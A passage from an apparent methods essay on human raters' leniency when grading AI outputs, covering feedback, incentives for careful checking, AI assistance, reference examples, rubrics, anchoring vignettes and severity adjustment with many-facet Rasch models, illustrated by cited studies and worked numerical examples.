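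The running example shows how a rater's pass rate can become more accurate while they get worse at telling good outputs from bad. Suppose the rater learns that they pass 73% of outputs when only 60% are good, and reacts by failing 130 more, chosen at random from those they would have passed. Their pass rate is now correct, but 22% of the outputs they pass are still bad, and they fail about 130 good outputs instead of 30. Their d' falls from 1.90 to about 1.2. Real raters wouldn't choose completely at random, but those who can't see the faults have little basis for choosing better.

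Leniency measured against reference marks is more informative, but it is still a poor guide to discernment. In Pulakos's experiment, students who were more lenient by this measure tended to be further from the reference marks (a correlation of 0.27), but they were about as good as the others at telling the managers apart. A fair test of training therefore needs to use new outputs with reference marks and report both how far the scores are from those marks and how well they separate good outputs from bad.

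### Feedback during the work

Raters can also get feedback on their real work, for example on seeded items. *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* (Sykes, Novaković and colleagues, 2009) tested this with 33 experienced examiners in England. Each examiner marked 100 answers to one 30-mark English exam question, in five daily batches of 20.

Two groups received graphs showing how far above or below the reference mark they had placed each answer. The other two saw only where they had departed from their own usual level of generosity. Within each pair, one group got feedback once, after the second batch, and the other got it three times. The average size of the examiners' errors changed as follows:

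| Batch | Feedback just before the batch | Average error in marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 2.55 |
| 2 | None | 2.43 |
| 3 | All four groups | 2.02 |
| 4 | Two groups | 1.75 |
| 5 | Two groups | 1.88 |

Examiners improved most after the first round of feedback. Their errors fell again in batch 4, whether or not they had received a second round, and neither the amount nor the type of feedback affected the improvement.

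It's not clear how much of the improvement came from feedback. Every group received it, so examiners may have improved because they were getting used to the question. The groups that never saw the reference marks improved as much as those that did, which practice or greater care would explain better than learning the standard would. Everyone also marked the batches in the same order, so the later ones may have been easier.

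Practice can help raters check AI outputs. In fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) found that raters working without AI help improved from 75.1% accuracy in the first wave to 82.7% in the third, which they attribute to practice.

The exam study also does not show whether feedback reduced leniency, because the analysis ignored the direction of errors. An examiner who went from two marks too generous to two marks too harsh would be recorded as unchanged. Sykes and colleagues cite earlier studies in which examiners did overcompensate after feedback. Such swings also make it harder to adjust an examiner's scores by a fixed amount.

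For AI outputs, one early round of feedback seems worth trying, but further rounds should require evidence that they help. To test whether feedback helps, a developer could give it to a random half of its raters, then compare both halves on the same new seeded items and record whether each error was too generous or too harsh.

### Incentives to check carefully

Even well-trained raters may not look hard enough if careful checking takes time and they face no consequences for passing bad work. To fail an output, they usually have to find a fault and perhaps explain it, while passing it takes one click.

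Seeded items can give raters only a weak incentive to check carefully. As a rough example, suppose 5% of a rater's outputs are seeded items, 40% of those are bad, and careful checking would cut the rater's false acceptance rate from 0.40 to 0.10. Each careful check then has a 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.006 chance of preventing a mistake that the developer would notice. If checking takes an extra two minutes, it is worthwhile for a rater who cares only about pay only if the penalty for such a mistake is at least 167 times two minutes' pay, which is more than five hours' pay.

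Most people presumably also want to do a good job, so the real incentive is stronger than this. But raters can avoid a large penalty for passing bad outputs by failing anything doubtful. The penalty therefore has to apply to failing good outputs too.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies how to pay annotators who compare two AI answers. In one version of the model, an annotator judges some comparisons carefully and answers the rest at random. The developer can't tell which are which, so it pays a bonus to annotators who do well enough on seeded comparisons, called "golden questions".

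The theory implies that golden questions should look like normal ones and have highly certain answers. Certainty makes carelessness easier to detect. Suppose an annotator is careful half the time and otherwise guesses at random between two answers. On a question where 95% of careful people would choose answer A, this annotator chooses A 72.5% of the time. On a question where careful people split 60 to 40, the annotator chooses the more popular answer 55% of the time instead of 60%. Detecting the carelessness takes about 25 times as many questions of the second kind. In an experiment with online workers, golden questions chosen this way revealed annotators' behavior better than standard attention checks.

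Clear-cut questions are good for detecting carelessness, but they don't show whether an annotator misses subtle faults. The model also treats careless answers as random noise. In practice, careless annotators may well favor longer or more agreeable answers, and paying annotators to be careful would then reduce bias as well as noise.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves, which avoids penalizing people whose preferences legitimately differ from an expert's. However, this check cannot detect a steady bias, because someone who always prefers the flattering answer is consistent.

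The same paper compares two ways of paying raters. A fixed bonus for passing a threshold gives raters little reason to improve if they are sure to pass or sure to fail, while a bonus that rises steadily with measured quality rewards every improvement. In the model, the developer's loss from being unable to observe quality directly shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a threshold bonus and 1/n with a steady one, where n is the number of answers checked. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss by a factor of about 2.3 with the threshold bonus and 4 with the steady one.

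Experiments with real bonuses have been less encouraging. Jain and colleagues offered some fact-checkers a bonus equal to their hourly rate if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Without AI help, these raters were right 68.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% for raters without a bonus, a difference that could easily be chance. They did better on sentences that an AI fact-checker had misjudged (67.1% against 61.4%), but this difference was barely significant. Recchia and colleagues also found no significant effect from telling participants about a £6 bonus. Their test was weak because the bonus depended on whether an AI system could improve its own answers by imitating the participant's questioning strategy, and nobody earned it.

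These results suggest that money can get raters to try harder on hard cases but is unlikely to help much when they do not know enough to find the fault.

### Help from AI systems

Raters who miss faults may do better if an AI system points them out or finds relevant evidence. But people may follow the AI when it is wrong.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, was unsure of its answer. Seeing the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model alone. This mostly helped people adopt correct answers rather than catch mistakes. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

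Jain and colleagues tried nine versions of an AI fact-checking assistant on 280 sentences the AI was unsure about. Only the version that showed raters the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved overall accuracy.

| | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |

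Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate where it was wrong. Once the raters had more practice, showing only evidence no longer helped, and a version with the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were on their own.

Another approach is to show raters arguments for both answers. Recchia and colleagues had 192 people ask GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, about difficult two-choice questions. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers were more often right when the model's own answer was wrong, but they were not significantly more accurate overall.

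Raters may also notice an AI's mistake without acting on it. In Dong and colleagues' study of teaching videos, experts revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing an altered AI score and 17% after seeing a correct one, even though they disagreed with the altered scores far more often.

AI critics can still find many errors that people miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI's critic models caught many more deliberately inserted bugs than human contractors, who spent a median of 50 minutes on each task. More recently, the AI reviewers that Litvak tested together caught 22 more of the 100 planted errors than the best one did alone. Combining critics is therefore a promising way to catch more faults, but it also combines their false alarms, which Litvak did not count.

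Helping raters catch more flawed work can also cause enough false alarms to outweigh the benefit. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studied AI systems that check other AI systems' work. Giving the checkers a detailed record of how the work was done reduced the share of flawed work they missed from 1.4% to 0%, but raised the share of correct work they flagged from 39% to 60%. For 500 flawed and 500 correct items, that means 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, so the record is worth using only if a miss does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. Labeling each piece of evidence with the option it described cut false alarms by up to 32 percentage points. People might respond differently to the same material, but the same calculation applies to human raters.

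The problem is worst when faults are rare. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes AI evaluators that flagged possible failures in a company's education software for human analysts. Only 0.6% of the flags were real failures, so analysts would have had to read about 167 flags to find one. The company softened the scoring rules, chose a suitable model for each evaluator, and had the evaluators flag a failure only when repeated runs all agreed. These changes increased the share of real failures among flags to 49%, and the evaluators still caught every severe failure in a test set. However, that set contained only unambiguous failures, so the changes may have caused the evaluators to miss some of the subtle ones that people are most likely to overlook.

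## Giving raters reference examples to judge against

Training works only as long as raters remember the standard. A developer can instead give them something to judge against while they work, such as scored examples, a fixed output to compare with each new one, or a list of specific checks.

### Scored examples beside the scale

A rater who grades chatbot replies for factual accuracy might see three sample replies next to the scale, scored 2, 4 and 6, with a reason for each score. Frame-of-reference training uses the same kind of example, but here the rater can see the examples while grading.

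Scored examples should reduce the leniency that comes from not knowing what a score means. If a rater thinks a reply with one invented source deserves a 5, seeing a similar reply marked 3 should correct them. The examples do little for a rater who doesn't notice that the source is invented, or who notices but wants to be kind. As with training, raters will copy any leniency in the panel that scored the examples.

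Describing each level in words does not seem to be enough. V-Dem, a research project in which experts rate democracy around the world, spells out what each answer to its questions means. For election violence, for example, the answers range from widespread violence with many deaths to none at all. V-Dem still assumes that one expert's "somewhat" may be another's "not really", so it estimates where each expert draws the line between levels. Experience with a wide range of cases may help more. V-Dem also asks new experts to rate some past years, such as 1900, 1925 and 1950. Preliminary analyses indicate this brings their scores closer to those of experts who rated the whole period. But nobody tells these experts the right answers, so this is only indirect evidence that scored examples help.

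Another way to clarify a scale is to say what share of items should get each score. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) tried this with a language model instead of people. They had GPT-5-mini rate the chief executives of S&P 500 companies from 1 to 5. With labels such as "meets expectations", it almost never gave a 1. When the instructions defined a 1 as the worst 20%, it still gave a 1 to only 0.2% of the executives, and the average rating rose from about 3.4 to 3.6.

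They also had the model write job applications at five levels of quality and rate them in separate sessions. Stating the shares spread the ratings out more but brought them barely closer to the intended levels, so a wider spread of scores does not prove better judgment.

For comparison with human raters, Rilke and Sliwka reanalyzed an earlier experiment that gave people a clear standard. Online workers typed out text from 100 hard-to-read images. Raters saw how a worker did on 10 of the images, along with the average and spread for all workers, and estimated the worker's score out of 100. The regression results imply that raters who knew of no bonus gave a worker with an average sample a score of about 43, close to the true average of 42.5. When the rating determined the worker's bonus, raters gave 9.7 points more for the same evidence, so the clear standard did not stop them from being generous.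 GPT-5-mini's ratings showed no such generosity when it got the same information, so results from model raters may not carry over to people.

### Comparing each output with a fixed reference

If a rater is too generous by the same amount b to every output, comparing two outputs cancels the leniency:

(quality of A + b) − (quality of B + b) = quality of A − quality of B

Comparison can also help when scores cluster at the top of the scale, since a rater who would give two outputs a 10 may still be able to say which is better. But knowing which is better does not show whether either output is good enough.

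Suppose the pass mark is 6, output A deserves a 3 and output B deserves a 5. A rater who is two points too generous scores them 5 and 7. The rater correctly prefers B, but comparing A with B doesn't show that both should fail. Comparing each with a reference output that deserves exactly 6 does show this, because the rater also scores the reference two points too high, at 8. The table includes an output D that deserves to pass.

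| Output | Deserved score | Score the rater would give | Verdict from that score | Comparison with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | Fail | Loses |
| B | 5 | 7 | Pass (wrong) | Loses |
| Reference | 6 | 8 | | |
| D | 8 | 10 | Pass | Wins |

Comparing outputs to a reference corrects for leniency only if the rater is equally generous to both. A rater who adds three points for fluency would judge a fluent output that deserves a 3 as equal to a plain reference that deserves a 6. One remedy is to keep two references at the pass mark, one fluent and one plain, and use whichever is closer to the output in fluency.

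Missed faults are harder to deal with. A rater who has seen the same reference a hundred times probably knows all its flaws but may miss flaws in the new output. The rater then prefers the new output too often. A developer can check for this by occasionally replacing the reference with a fresh output of the same quality.

Comparing outputs only with each other does not anchor the overall level of the ratings. Rilke and Sliwka cite earlier psychological research in which people gave more varied and more accurate ratings when they compared employees. In their own experiments with GPT-5-mini, rating job applications five at a time instead of singly also reduced the average error, from 0.75 to 0.51 points with the ordinary labels. But the average rating fell by 0.27 points for the applications and rose by 0.21 for the chief executives. The model could compare the items with each other, but it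 had no example showing where a given score should begin.

### What scores add to rankings

Keeping only the order in which each rater puts the outputs removes differences in how raters use the scale, but it also discards useful signal. Wang and Shah (2019) proved in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that this loss occurs even if each rater distorts the scale in an arbitrary and unknown way.

In their example, two items are worth 4 and 7. The first rater would score them 1 and 5, and the second would score them 6 and 8. Each rater gets a different item at random. Rankings are useless here because neither rater sees both items. Choosing the item with the higher score is right under one assignment and wrong under the other, so it is no better than a coin toss.

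Wang and Shah's rule usually chooses the item with the higher score, and does so more often when the gap is large. One version chooses it with probability (1 + w)/2, where w = gap/(1 + gap). This gives:

| Who rates what | Score of worse item | Score of better item | Chance of choosing the better item |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater gets the worse item | 1 | 8 | 94% |
| First rater gets the better item | 6 | 5 | 25% |

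The average is about 59%. The rule beats chance because the better item leads by 7 under one assignment and trails by only 1 under the other. These gaps add up to 6 (7 − 1), which is also the sum of how much more each rater would give the better item than the worse one (4 + 2). That sum is positive for any two raters who score better items higher, so the gaps favor the better item on balance.

The proof requires every rater to give a better item a strictly higher score, apart from random noise. Raters can break this condition by giving the same top score to items of different quality, or by scoring a worse item higher because it is more fluent. Items must be assigned to raters at random, and the rule must also be random, because Wang and Shah show that no fixed rule is guaranteed to beat chance. They extend the result to ranking many items when each rater scores a randomly chosen pair, assuming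 that every true order is equally likely before any scores are seen.

The rule is guaranteed only to do better than rankings alone, perhaps by very little. It can also make results worse when raters are accurate. If both raters gave the correct scores of 4 and 7, the rule would choose the better item 87.5% of the time instead of always. Wang and Shah also caution that in quick online tasks people's scores may not match their own rankings, which are often faster to collect. The result is a good reason to record scores alongside preferences, but not to make decisions with this rule. The rule also doesn't help with the absolute level of scores, since it only puts items in order.

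### Replacing one score with specific checks

A rubric replaces a single overall score with specific checks, such as whether every cited source exists. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation* argues that people are not good at using one number to rate a long answer against a complex standard. Specific checks make a good general impression less likely to raise the score. They can also alert raters to faults they would have missed, which scored examples do only if they contain a similar fault.

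Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, tested rubrics with raters that were language models, not people. Four models recommended treatments for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes. For half of the recommendations, the models had reference documents, which should have improved their advice. The same models then rated all the advice on seven questions, with and without a patient-specific rubric that three senior diabetes specialists had validated.

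| Range across the seven questions | Without rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 74 to 78 | 27 to 66 |
| Share of scores of 80 or more | 41% to 52% | 11% to 34% |
| Lead of advice written with documents | 10 to 17 points | 20 to 72 points |

The biggest drop, about 50 points, was on whether the treatment met Korea's insurance rules, which the models probably did not know well. Telling the raters to be strict rather than lenient lowered their scores by 1.3 to 3.5 points without the rubric and by 4.2 to 8.2 points with it. The rubric also reversed the ranking of Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5. Gemma-4's advice scored higher on all seven questions without the rubric, but lower on all seven with it.

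The rubric made the raters harsher and more discriminating, but these results do not show that it made them more accurate, because Baek and colleagues did not compare the scores with clinicians' judgments. Raters also scored differently with the rubric, giving each element 0, 1 or 2 points towards a total instead of choosing a number from 0 to 100. Baek and colleagues attribute the larger lead of the advice written with documents to its closer match with the rubric, so the rubric may have rewarded advice for following the same guidance as well as for being good. The rubric also made one rater less consistent, raising the standard deviation of its scores across repeated runs from 5.7 to 12.6.

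The closest human counterpart is exam marking, where examiners work from mark schemes. In the Ofqual data, examiners showed almost no overall leniency in physics, where most answers are clearly right or wrong, but their marks differed considerably from the reference marks in English literature. This suggests that specific checks work best when each has a clear answer, although the data compare subjects rather than marking with and without a rubric.

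Raters can still be lenient within each check, especially if they can give partial credit. With ten checks worth two points each, a rater who gives 1 instead of 0 on four failed checks adds 20 percentage points to the score. Adding up the checks can also hide a serious fault. Medical advice that passes nine out of ten checks but recommends a dangerous dose would score 90%. Failing a check for such a fault should be enough to fail the whole output.

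A rubric also leaves out whatever its writers didn't think of. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, warn that very concrete questions about broad concepts often make answers more reliable but not more valid. Raters may agree perfectly on ten checks that miss what makes an answer helpful. It seems wise to keep an overall score alongside the checks and investigate outputs where the two conflict.

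The University of New Hampshire post proposes that people list the information a good answer must contain and a language model then check each output for it. This removes human leniency from the scoring step, but the model can still make errors when matching text to the list.

### Rescaling scores with anchoring vignettes

References can also correct scores after the rating is done. King and colleagues developed anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people that survey respondents rate on the same scale they use to rate themselves. Everyone rates the same descriptions, so differences in those ratings reveal differences in how people use the scale.

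Respondents in China (430 people) and Mexico (551) rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. They also rated five imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water, ranging from a woman whose preferred candidate was about to win an election on the issue to a man who could not vote and suffered in silence. The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans in the raw answers, but the order reversed after the correction. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of the man who suffered in silence.

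The simplest correction replaces each answer with its position among the person's own vignette ratings. To apply this to AI outputs, raters could score three fixed outputs as well as the new ones:

| | Weak reference | Reference at the pass mark | Strong reference | New output | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater, output X | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Harsh rater, output Y | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

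Position 1 means below the weak reference, 2 means level with it, 3 means between it and the pass-mark reference, and so on up to 7, which means above the strong reference. Output X has a higher raw score than Y, but X should fail and Y should pass. The method does not assume that a rater's leniency is constant. If the references are sound, it also corrects leniency that all the raters share. But it can't recover differences that are lost when a rater gives outputs of different quality the same score. If the lenient rater gave both the pass-mark reference and the strong one a 7, a new output with a 7 could belong at position 4, 5 or 6.

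The correction depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for whatever else they rate. With AI outputs, this would fail if raters recognized the references and graded them more carefully than other outputs. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone sees the same level of quality in a given vignette, apart from random error. This would fail if some raters noticed a subtle fault in a reference and others missed it.

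Both assumptions have often failed when people rate their own health. *Slipping anchor* (Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues, 2011) rejected both for older people in England rating their physical and cognitive functioning, although a less demanding test did not reject response consistency for cognition. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* studied eight countries in Africa and Asia and found violations of both between countries, though vignette equivalence held within some of them. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) also describes the assumptions as often violated, and tried pictures in place of text.

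Response consistency is more plausible for raters of AI outputs, because they judge the references and the new outputs in the same role. In a closer parallel, *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions* (de la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) used three imaginary parties to correct the ratings that 666 experts gave to real ones. Only 8 of the original 735 experts put the imaginary parties in the wrong order. The raw and corrected positions correlated at 0.992, though some parties moved noticeably. This suggests that the correction may change little when experts already understand the scale in much the same way, but it does not prove that the assumptions hold.

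A developer would probably need separate reference examples for each criterion. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues gave roughly 3,350 online workers questions that should have had the same answer for everyone. They found substantial differences in how people used the scale, some general and some specific to one aspect of well-being. By analogy, references for factual accuracy may not reveal how lenient a rater is about tone.

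### How reference examples can do harm

A visible example may pull raters' scores towards its own score. Suppose raters move each score a fifth of the way towards an example marked 6. An output that deserves a 1 gets a 2, and one that deserves a 3 gets a 3.6. The example has made raters more lenient towards these weak outputs and narrowed the gap between the two scores from 2 points to 1.6. The outputs stay in the same order if all raters see the same example, but may not if different raters see different ones.

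Seeing a suggested score for the item being judged can have a related effect. According to the University of New Hampshire post, Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw a system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. An example of a different output probably influences raters less. Showing examples from the whole range, including clear failures, should at least keep that influence from always raising scores.

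Raters' standards also shift as they work. The same post describes "criteria drift", which Shankar and colleagues (2024) documented: people refine their criteria as they grade, and some criteria depend on the outputs they see. If raters grade one model's outputs in the first week and another's in the second, a change in their standards will look like a difference between the models. Mixing the two models' outputs prevents this. Raters can also try a rubric on a first batch, revise it, and regrade that batch under the final version. Regrading the same references at intervals shows whether standards are still shifting. V-Dem similarly reviews all its vignette ratings after each annual update and rewrites some of the vignettes that experts rate inconsistently.

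As models improve, references go out of date. Suppose a new model's odds of beating the reference are 1.5 times those of the old model. If the old model won 50% of its comparisons, the new one would win 60%. If the old model already won 95%, the new one would win 96.6%, and detecting the difference would take about six times as many comparisons. Raters may also learn from old examples to look for obvious mistakes that newer models rarely make.

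Replacing the references solves these problems but can change the standard without anyone noticing. A reference at the pass mark should stay in use as long as the pass mark is right, with stronger references added to tell better models apart. When a reference must be replaced, raters can judge some outputs against both the old and the new one. V-Dem links its historical and modern ratings this way, by having the historical experts also rate 20 years that the modern experts cover.

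## Adjusting scores for each rater's severity

Training and reference examples act on raters before or while they score. Severity adjustment instead changes the scores afterward, using an estimate of how lenient or severe each rater is. The simplest version rests on an additive model:

score = quality of the output + rater effect + noise

The rater effect is positive for a lenient rater and negative for a severe one. Ignoring noise for now, suppose Ana scores outputs 1 to 4 and Ben scores outputs 3 to 6.

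| Output | Ana | Ben | Raw average | Adjusted using the overlap | Adjusted by centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | | 5 | 4 | 4.75 |
| 2 | 6 | | 6 | 5 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.25 |
| 6 | | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7.25 |

Ana and Ben both scored outputs 3 and 4, and Ana gave each of them 2 points more. If we set the average rater effect to zero, Ana's is +1 and Ben's is −1. After we subtract these effects, output 5 scores 2 points higher than output 2, although their raw scores are the same. The adjustment removes the difference between Ana and Ben, but not any leniency they share.

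### How centering can delete a real difference

Shifting each rater's scores until all raters have the same average ignores the overlap, and it gives the wrong correction when some raters scored better outputs than others. Ana's average is 6.5 and Ben's is 6, so this method lowers Ana's scores by 0.25 and raises Ben's by 0.25. Outputs 2 and 5 end up half a point apart instead of 2 points because Ben's outputs were 1.5 points better than Ana's on average, which hid most of the difference in severity.

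Centering can also do harm when the scores need no correction. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally generous, but Ben receives outputs that are one point better. Centering then lowers Ben's scores by half a point and raises Ana's by the same amount. This erases the real difference between the two batches, and two outputs of the same quality end up a point apart if different people scored them.

Thomas Eckes's chapter *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Council of Europe, 2009) includes an example from a German writing test in which eighteen raters scored essays on a four-level scale. One rater's scores averaged 3.45 and another's 3.48, so centering would have treated the two as equally severe. But the first rater had received much stronger essays. For essays of average quality, the first rater's estimated average was 3.15 and the second's was 3.94, a gap of about 0.8 levels.

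### Random assignment, overlap and shrinkage

Random assignment gives all raters outputs of the same average quality in the long run, so a high average score becomes better evidence of leniency. In a small batch, a rater can still get unusually good or bad outputs by chance. If output quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, the average quality of 4 random outputs has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the average quality of 100 has a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

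Overlap avoids this problem because both raters judge the same outputs, so noise is the only remaining source of error. If the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 1 point, the average difference between two raters on m shared outputs has a standard error of √(2/m). That is 1 point for 2 shared outputs and 0.2 points for 50, so Ana and Ben would need to share far more than two.

Shrinkage means subtracting only part of an uncertain estimate. For a rater with n randomly assigned outputs and no overlap, the best share to subtract is

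L² / (L² + (Q² + N²)/n)

where L, Q and N are the standard deviations of raters' leniency, output quality and noise. Take L = 0.5 and Q = N = 1. A rater whose 4 scores average one point above everyone else's should then lose a third of a point per score. A rater with 100 such scores should lose 0.93.

Under the same assumptions, with one score per output, the correlation between scores and true quality works out as follows:

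| Outputs per rater | Raw scores | Centered | Adjusted with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With 4 outputs per rater, centering damages the useful signal more than the leniency did. With 9, it neither helps nor hurts. The gains are modest however many outputs each rater scores, because even knowing each rater's leniency exactly would not remove the noise and would raise the correlation only to 0.71.

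Shrinkage does not correct for biased task assignment. If a developer gives its most experienced raters the hardest tasks, where outputs tend to be worse, the formula will still count part of the difference in quality as severity.

### The record in peer review

Machine learning conferences have tried such corrections for over twenty years. Scarpiniti and Comminiello (2026), in *The IJCNN 2025 Review Process*, trace them to NIPS (now NeurIPS), which began using an additive model with a form of shrinkage in 2002. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, saw the corrected scores alongside the originals and used both.

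Reviewer normalization went worse at ICML, another large conference, in 2012. Its program chair, John Langford, found it "significantly harmful", according to *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (Ding, Kamath and colleagues, 2022). He said this was because the papers each reviewer received differed in quality much more than reviewers differed in their habits, and because each reviewer had only a few papers. The first row of the table above describes a similar situation. Langford gave no figures, so it's hard to know how large the harm was.

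*Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) assumes that each reviewer may stretch or squeeze the scale as well as shift it. The method chooses the paper qualities and straight-line scoring rules that explain all the scores with the least noise. A straight line has two unknowns, its slope and its height, so linking two reviewers takes two shared papers instead of one.

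They tested whether it could find the best 10% of 1,000 simulated papers and the top half of real homework assignments that students had graded for each other. For the homework, they used the average mark from teaching assistants as the ground truth.

| Method | Share of simulated selections that were correct | Share of homework selections that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 39.2% | 80.9% |
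| Quadratic programming (an older correction) | 69.2% | 80.3% |
| Bayesian model (an older correction) | 71.5% | 79.4% |
| Least square calibration | 80.1% | 82.2% |

The large gains came from simulated reviewers who followed straight-line scoring rules, as these corrections assume. On real grades, the new method beat the plain average by only 1.3 percentage points. Both older corrections did slightly worse than no correction, though they did slightly better on the average quality of the homework they selected. The Bayesian model dates from NIPS 2013, so these results give little reason to think the corrections at NIPS 2013 helped much.

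The International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN) used corrected scores more cautiously in 2025. It received 5,526 papers, and reviewers handled about 2.4 each, which is too few to reveal much about anyone's severity. The organizers accepted or rejected papers directly when the raw and corrected rankings agreed, and read the reviews more carefully when they didn't. Scarpiniti and Comminiello do not compare the decisions with any outside measure of quality, but using the correction only to choose which reviews to reread limits the harm from errors in it.

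Severity adjustment should work better for AI outputs than for conference papers. A rater may score hundreds of outputs, and a developer can assign outputs at random and have more than one rater score the same ones. The developer can also reuse severity estimates from earlier projects, much as Ding and colleagues suggest that conferences could use other conferences' information about a reviewer. But those estimates may not apply to a different kind of task, since a rater who is lenient about tone may not be lenient about code.

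### The many-facet Rasch model

The additive model treats a point of leniency as the same everywhere on the scale, but a lenient rater can't add a point to an output that already deserves full marks. The many-facet Rasch model deals with this by predicting the odds of one score against the score just below it:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − item difficulty − rater severity − threshold

P_k is the probability that the rater gives score k. The items are criteria such as factual accuracy. Each step on the scale has its own threshold because going from 6 to 7 may be harder than going from 3 to 4.

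The units are logits, or log-odds. Suppose an output has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5, and the step from 5 to 6 has a threshold of 1. For a lenient rater with a severity of −1, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5, so a 6 is about 1.6 times as likely as a 5. For a harsh rater with a severity of +1, the right-hand side is −1.5, so a 5 is about 4.5 times as likely as a 6.

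The same amount of leniency therefore has different effects at different points on the scale. With pass/fail verdicts, one logit of leniency raises the chance of passing from 50% to 73% for a borderline output, but only from 95% to 98% for a good one. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that treating scores as evenly spaced causes errors in leaderboards of AI models that more data cannot fix.

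The model can compare two raters only if a chain of shared outputs connects them. In the German writing test, 17 of the 18 raters fell into three groups that had no essays in common. The remaining rater linked the groups by scoring two essays from each of the other 17. One group had only two raters, so just four essays connected it to the rest. If the linking rater was unusually harsh on those four, both raters in that group would look more lenient than they were. Several linking raters, or a set of outputs that everyone scores, would be safer.

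The standard model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that each rater's severity stays constant. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, relax both assumptions. In their version, a rater can be harsher on some subjects than others, the previous subject can influence the current score, and the rater's ability to tell subjects apart can change over a session. Estimating these additional unknowns takes more data.

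Even a well-linked design can produce adjustments that make little sense. *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, by Niu, Bradley and colleagues, fitted the model to human ratings of how unsafe chatbot conversations were. Five raters judged the same 100 conversations, and their severities spanned 2.49 logits. High scores meant harm, but the model assigns high severity to raters who give low scores, so the rater with the highest "severity" was the one who reported the least harm. In the ordinary sense, this rater was the most lenient towards the chatbot.

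The six safety questions also did not seem to measure a single quality, so one adjusted total could be misleading. Niu and colleagues point out that people may legitimately disagree about what is harmful. Adjusting for severity would treat that disagreement as error.

The model normally measures raters only against each other, but fixing some of its values in advance can let it measure them against an outside standard. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used human ratings to estimate how hateful a set of social media comments were, then held those estimates fixed to measure the severity of nine language models on the human scale. Similarly, a developer could fix the quality of some outputs at their reference marks and estimate how lenient raters are compared with those marks.

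### Testing the news summary result

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a many-facet Rasch model to adjust news summary scores for each rater's severity. They had 6,312 ratings from 15 raters, covering 639 articles and 19 "systems", including human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. On raw scores, the best AI systems were two that had learned from example summaries without human feedback. After the adjustment, two systems trained with human feedback topped the ranking, ahead of even the human-written summaries.

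If the new ranking is right, a developer relying on raw scores would have chosen the wrong system. But there are several reasons to doubt that ranking.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each system's summaries after finding that they could not estimate a single model with the system as an additional term. Each model needs its own zero point, so an estimated quality of 1 logit may represent different levels of quality for two systems. Separate models also allow a rater's severity to differ between systems. If a rater gives low scores to just one system, the model may treat those scores as severity even if the rater noticed real faults.

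Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of each article they judged. A rater who is equally harsh on all 19 lowers every system's score by about the same amount, so constant severity should have had little effect on the raw ranking. The change could have come from raters using the scale differently for different systems or from estimation error.

One of the feedback-trained systems moved from third to second among the AI systems even under a simpler model with no rater terms, so some of the change did not depend on correcting for raters.

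Finally, no outside reference marks show that the adjusted ranking is more accurate. Many summaries also had only one rater, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the results a proof of concept.

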